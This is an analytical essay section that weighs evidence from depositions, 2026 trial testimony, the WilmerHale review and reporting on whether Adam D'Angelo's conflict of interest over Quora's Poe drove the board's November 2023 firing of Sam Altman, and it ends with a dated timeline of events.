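Heath published Toner's account in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. According to her, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. Toner was surprised because the directors had already agreed on a test for conflicts, which barred them from close involvement with any company that trained its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora ran Poe on other companies' models, so D'Angelo passed. Inflection trained its own, so the test would explain why Hoffman had to leave the board and D'Angelo did not.

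When Toner objected, Brockman argued instead that D'Angelo's position as both customer and director was causing communication difficulties inside the company. (Altman later said publicly, in November, that having a customer on the board had been helpful.) Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before trying to remove him. She later found out that Altman had either never had that conversation or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. Brockman testified about the dispute at the trial in May 2026. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least partial recusal, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT.

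D'Angelo had a conflict of interest that OpenAI's two most senior managers said was serious. Toner suspected that they were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become a more demanding director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. But she was his ally in the later vote, and Brockman's objection makes sense without a hidden motive. The board's test was about who trained models, so it didn't cover custom bots, which a company can offer without training a model. By November, OpenAI and Quora were competing over these bots.

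If D'Angelo knew about the April email, it is more plausible that he feared for his board seat, but Toner's account leaves unclear whether he knew. He would have had that motive even without GPTs. It would have dated from the spring and come from Altman using Poe against him, rather than from anything OpenAI did to Poe.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025. A lawyer for Musk asked him which of the independent directors had requested his 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, and Sutskever answered that it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo". He remembered D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots, but didn't remember when, and said all three directors might have asked together.

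By then Sutskever had told the independent directors what he thought of Altman. His memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and Sutskever testified that he thought the right response was to fire him. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak.

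D'Angelo was therefore an active participant, and perhaps the person who turned a colleague's complaints into a written case. But he did not need to persuade Sutskever to remove Altman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". This removes one of the original arguments for the theory. Stevenson had looked for another driving force because Sutskever changed his mind so quickly, but Sutskever has since explained that he did so because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", not because he had stopped believing the charges.

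The parts of the memo that lawyers discussed in the deposition cover Altman's treatment of executives, his departure from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the safety review of a model. Quora had no obvious commercial interest in these subjects. But Sutskever chose the memo's contents, so they are weak evidence of what D'Angelo hoped to find.

The evidence in the memo was also weaker than its length suggests, because Sutskever had relied on Murati for stories about other executives without checking with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Toner and McCauley accepted this material too, which weakens the argument that D'Angelo accepted it because he had already made up his mind.

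### What the other witnesses said

Toner testified by video that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight.

McCauley was more specific. In the part of her deposition that Heath quotes, a lawyer put six matters to her and she agreed that each had contributed:

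- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his claim that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped that board's review
- his failure to tell the directors before ChatGPT came out
- his false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board
- his false report that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

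McCauley's list does not include Poe, GPTs or the GPT Store. It includes DevDay indirectly, because OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo there, but the complaint was about what Altman had told colleagues about a safety review. Poe could also sell access to a new OpenAI model to its own subscribers. The list may not be complete, because McCauley was answering a lawyer's questions. According to Local News Matters, she added at the trial that the directors had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty.

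D'Angelo had a grievance of his own about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in young AI companies. Toner testified that other founders and investors asked him about the fund at a dinner. He emailed the board to ask how it worked, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it. The fund held $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman took no fees or share of the profits, as TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) notes, but while he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI, he had not told the directors that he owned the fund.

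D'Angelo also joined Toner and McCauley in objecting when Altman proposed a donation to the campaign of Will Hurd, whom Altman expected to return to the board. Toner remembered the proposed amount as several hundred thousand dollars. These episodes gave D'Angelo reasons to distrust Altman that had nothing to do with Poe, and they are the best evidence that he didn't need a commercial reason to vote as he did. His questions about Altman's conflicts of interest are a little awkward, though, because he had one himself.

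Murati's testimony covers much of the same ground as Sutskever's memo because she was his main source. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field quotes her as saying that her concerns were "completely management related". Her text messages are more useful because she wrote them during the crisis, when she had no testimony to defend. On the night of 19 to 20 November, she told Altman that the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. She also wrote that they did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build). If D'Angelo had a different reason, he did not share it with her, or she did not pass it on.

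In the same exchange, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently a new line-up of directors. So D'Angelo was looking for a compromise before the employees sent the board their letter.

Altman told the jury he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest. Ortutay and O'Brien's account of Altman's testimony includes no accusation against D'Angelo.

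Poe rarely came up in court, but this is only weak evidence against the theory. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, so a theory that blamed a director instead would not have helped them. Doubts about the old board were useful to OpenAI's lawyers, one of whom asked Sutskever about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, and through it to the family that helped found Anthropic. But D'Angelo still sat on OpenAI's board, so its lawyers probably didn't want to accuse him of betraying the company.

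What the public knows about D'Angelo's reasons comes almost entirely from other people. Heath names seven people whose depositions the court partly unsealed, and D'Angelo is not one of them. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* collects early trial exhibits, including an April 2018 email in which Zilis told Musk that D'Angelo was likely to take Musk's old seat. D'Angelo did not immediately respond when WIRED asked him about Brockman's testimony.

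### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and the board's two new members, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the work. According to a summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it, and that they acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

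Two of these findings make some versions of the Poe theory less likely. If the pace of development was not the reason for the firing, D'Angelo probably did not persuade his colleagues by appealing to a shared wish to slow OpenAI down, which would have been the natural way to delay the GPT Store. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, so D'Angelo was presumably not hoping for a collapse that would send ChatGPT's customers to Poe.

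OpenAI's summary does not mention Poe or D'Angelo's conflict of interest, either as a cause of the firing or as something the firm ruled out. A breakdown in trust is compatible with the weak version of the theory. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy at the same time, but Altman's investments were as good a reason for that as D'Angelo's role at Quora.

Nobody outside can check how closely the firm looked at any director's motives. OpenAI never published a written report, and the *New Yorker* later found that the investigators had delivered their conclusions orally. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that this bothered Zilis more than anything else about the episode. She testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman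 had proposed him as a director earlier in 2023. But her doubts were about leniency towards Altman. A reviewer who favoured Altman would have had no personal reason to hide any selfish motive D'Angelo had for firing him, apart from the embarrassment of sharing a three-person board with D'Angelo.

### Accounts based on interviews

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, interviewed dozens of insiders for *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, she found that the firing was caused by power struggles, politicking and an alleged pattern of untruths. She traces the board's distrust partly to summer 2023, when an unnamed director learned about the startup fund by chance at a dinner party. Toner's deposition makes it almost certain that the director was D'Angelo. In a podcast interview quoted in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey described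 "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board".

That struggle is a serious alternative to the Poe theory because it also gives D'Angelo a self-interested motive. Altman had tried to remove him in April and was trying to remove Toner in the autumn. If Altman had filled the empty seats with allies, the independent directors could no longer have overruled him. A director could object to that because he wanted to keep his own position or because he cared about the nonprofit's independence, and probably for both reasons.

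Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes Sutskever and Murati bringing their worries about Altman to the independent directors that autumn. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the *New Yorker* based on more than a hundred interviews. They described the memos by Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They counted about seventy pages of Sutskever's material, while he had spoken of 52. The difference may be due to a separate memo he had written about Brockman. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the investigation, Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of concerns they already had.

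Farrow and Marantz also describe a call after the firing in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. Zvi quotes his reply in *OpenAI #16*: "This is just so fucked up." The directors thus made the same complaint to Altman in private as they had in public.

During the negotiations, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and "adam" (D'Angelo), with Taylor to handle the investigation. Altman may only have been repeating a compromise he had already accepted. But if he believed that D'Angelo had just fired him to protect Poe, it is strange that he was willing to propose a board that included D'Angelo.

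These accounts agree with one another and with the testimony, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they draw on many of the same people. The former directors also had a strong interest in showing that they had dismissed a popular chief executive for good reasons. If D'Angelo had been thinking about Poe, Toner and McCauley might not have known, or might not have wanted to say so. The documents from 2022 and 2023 deserve more weight than anyone's later recollections.

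### The directors' deliberations and DevDay

The order of events is the most damaging evidence against the strong version of the theory. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman started lying to other directors to get her off the board after her paper appeared, according to notes in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. She dated this to late October 2023, when she said the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. Executives had also been giving them evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations", as quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*.

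| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | Murati puts her complaints about Altman's management in writing | Field |
| By November 2022 | Sutskever is considering action to remove Altman | Reuters |
| Winter 2022 | Altman tells the board that three GPT-4 enhancements have safety approval; only one does | TBPN Digest |
| April 2023 | Altman proposes that D'Angelo leave the board | Heath |
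| Summer 2023 | D'Angelo hears about the startup fund at a dinner and begins asking questions | Heath; Futurism |
| Autumn 2023 | Sutskever takes his concerns to Toner and later sends the independent directors his memo | Ortutay and O'Brien; *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* |
| Late October 2023 | The directors are seriously discussing whether to fire Altman | Toner's 2024 interview |
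| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI presents GPTs at DevDay | OpenAI |
| 16 November 2023 | Four directors sign the document dismissing Altman | Field |

If Toner's dates are right, DevDay cannot have started the effort to remove Altman. She gave those dates from memory the following spring, but Sutskever's testimony and Murati's 2022 document also suggest that the complaints were long-standing.

D'Angelo may have heard about GPTs before DevDay, perhaps in October. If so, competition with Poe could still have been a motive, but Stevenson's version of the theory would be wrong.

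The directors had reason to hurry because they were afraid that Altman would find out. If he had managed to replace Toner with an ally, the remaining three would have been one vote short of removing him. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The haste might also look suspicious because OpenAI had promised to open the GPT Store by the end of November, but the risk of losing a vote was more pressing.

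The chronology does not show when D'Angelo made up his mind. He could have been undecided until DevDay, even after serious talks about a dismissal. Sutskever could not remember when D'Angelo asked him for the screenshots, so that request might have come before or after Altman presented GPTs. A dated message from D'Angelo would greatly help establish the timing. If he asked for the screenshots in October, he was already helping to build a case against Altman before the product launch that supposedly turned D'Angelo against him.
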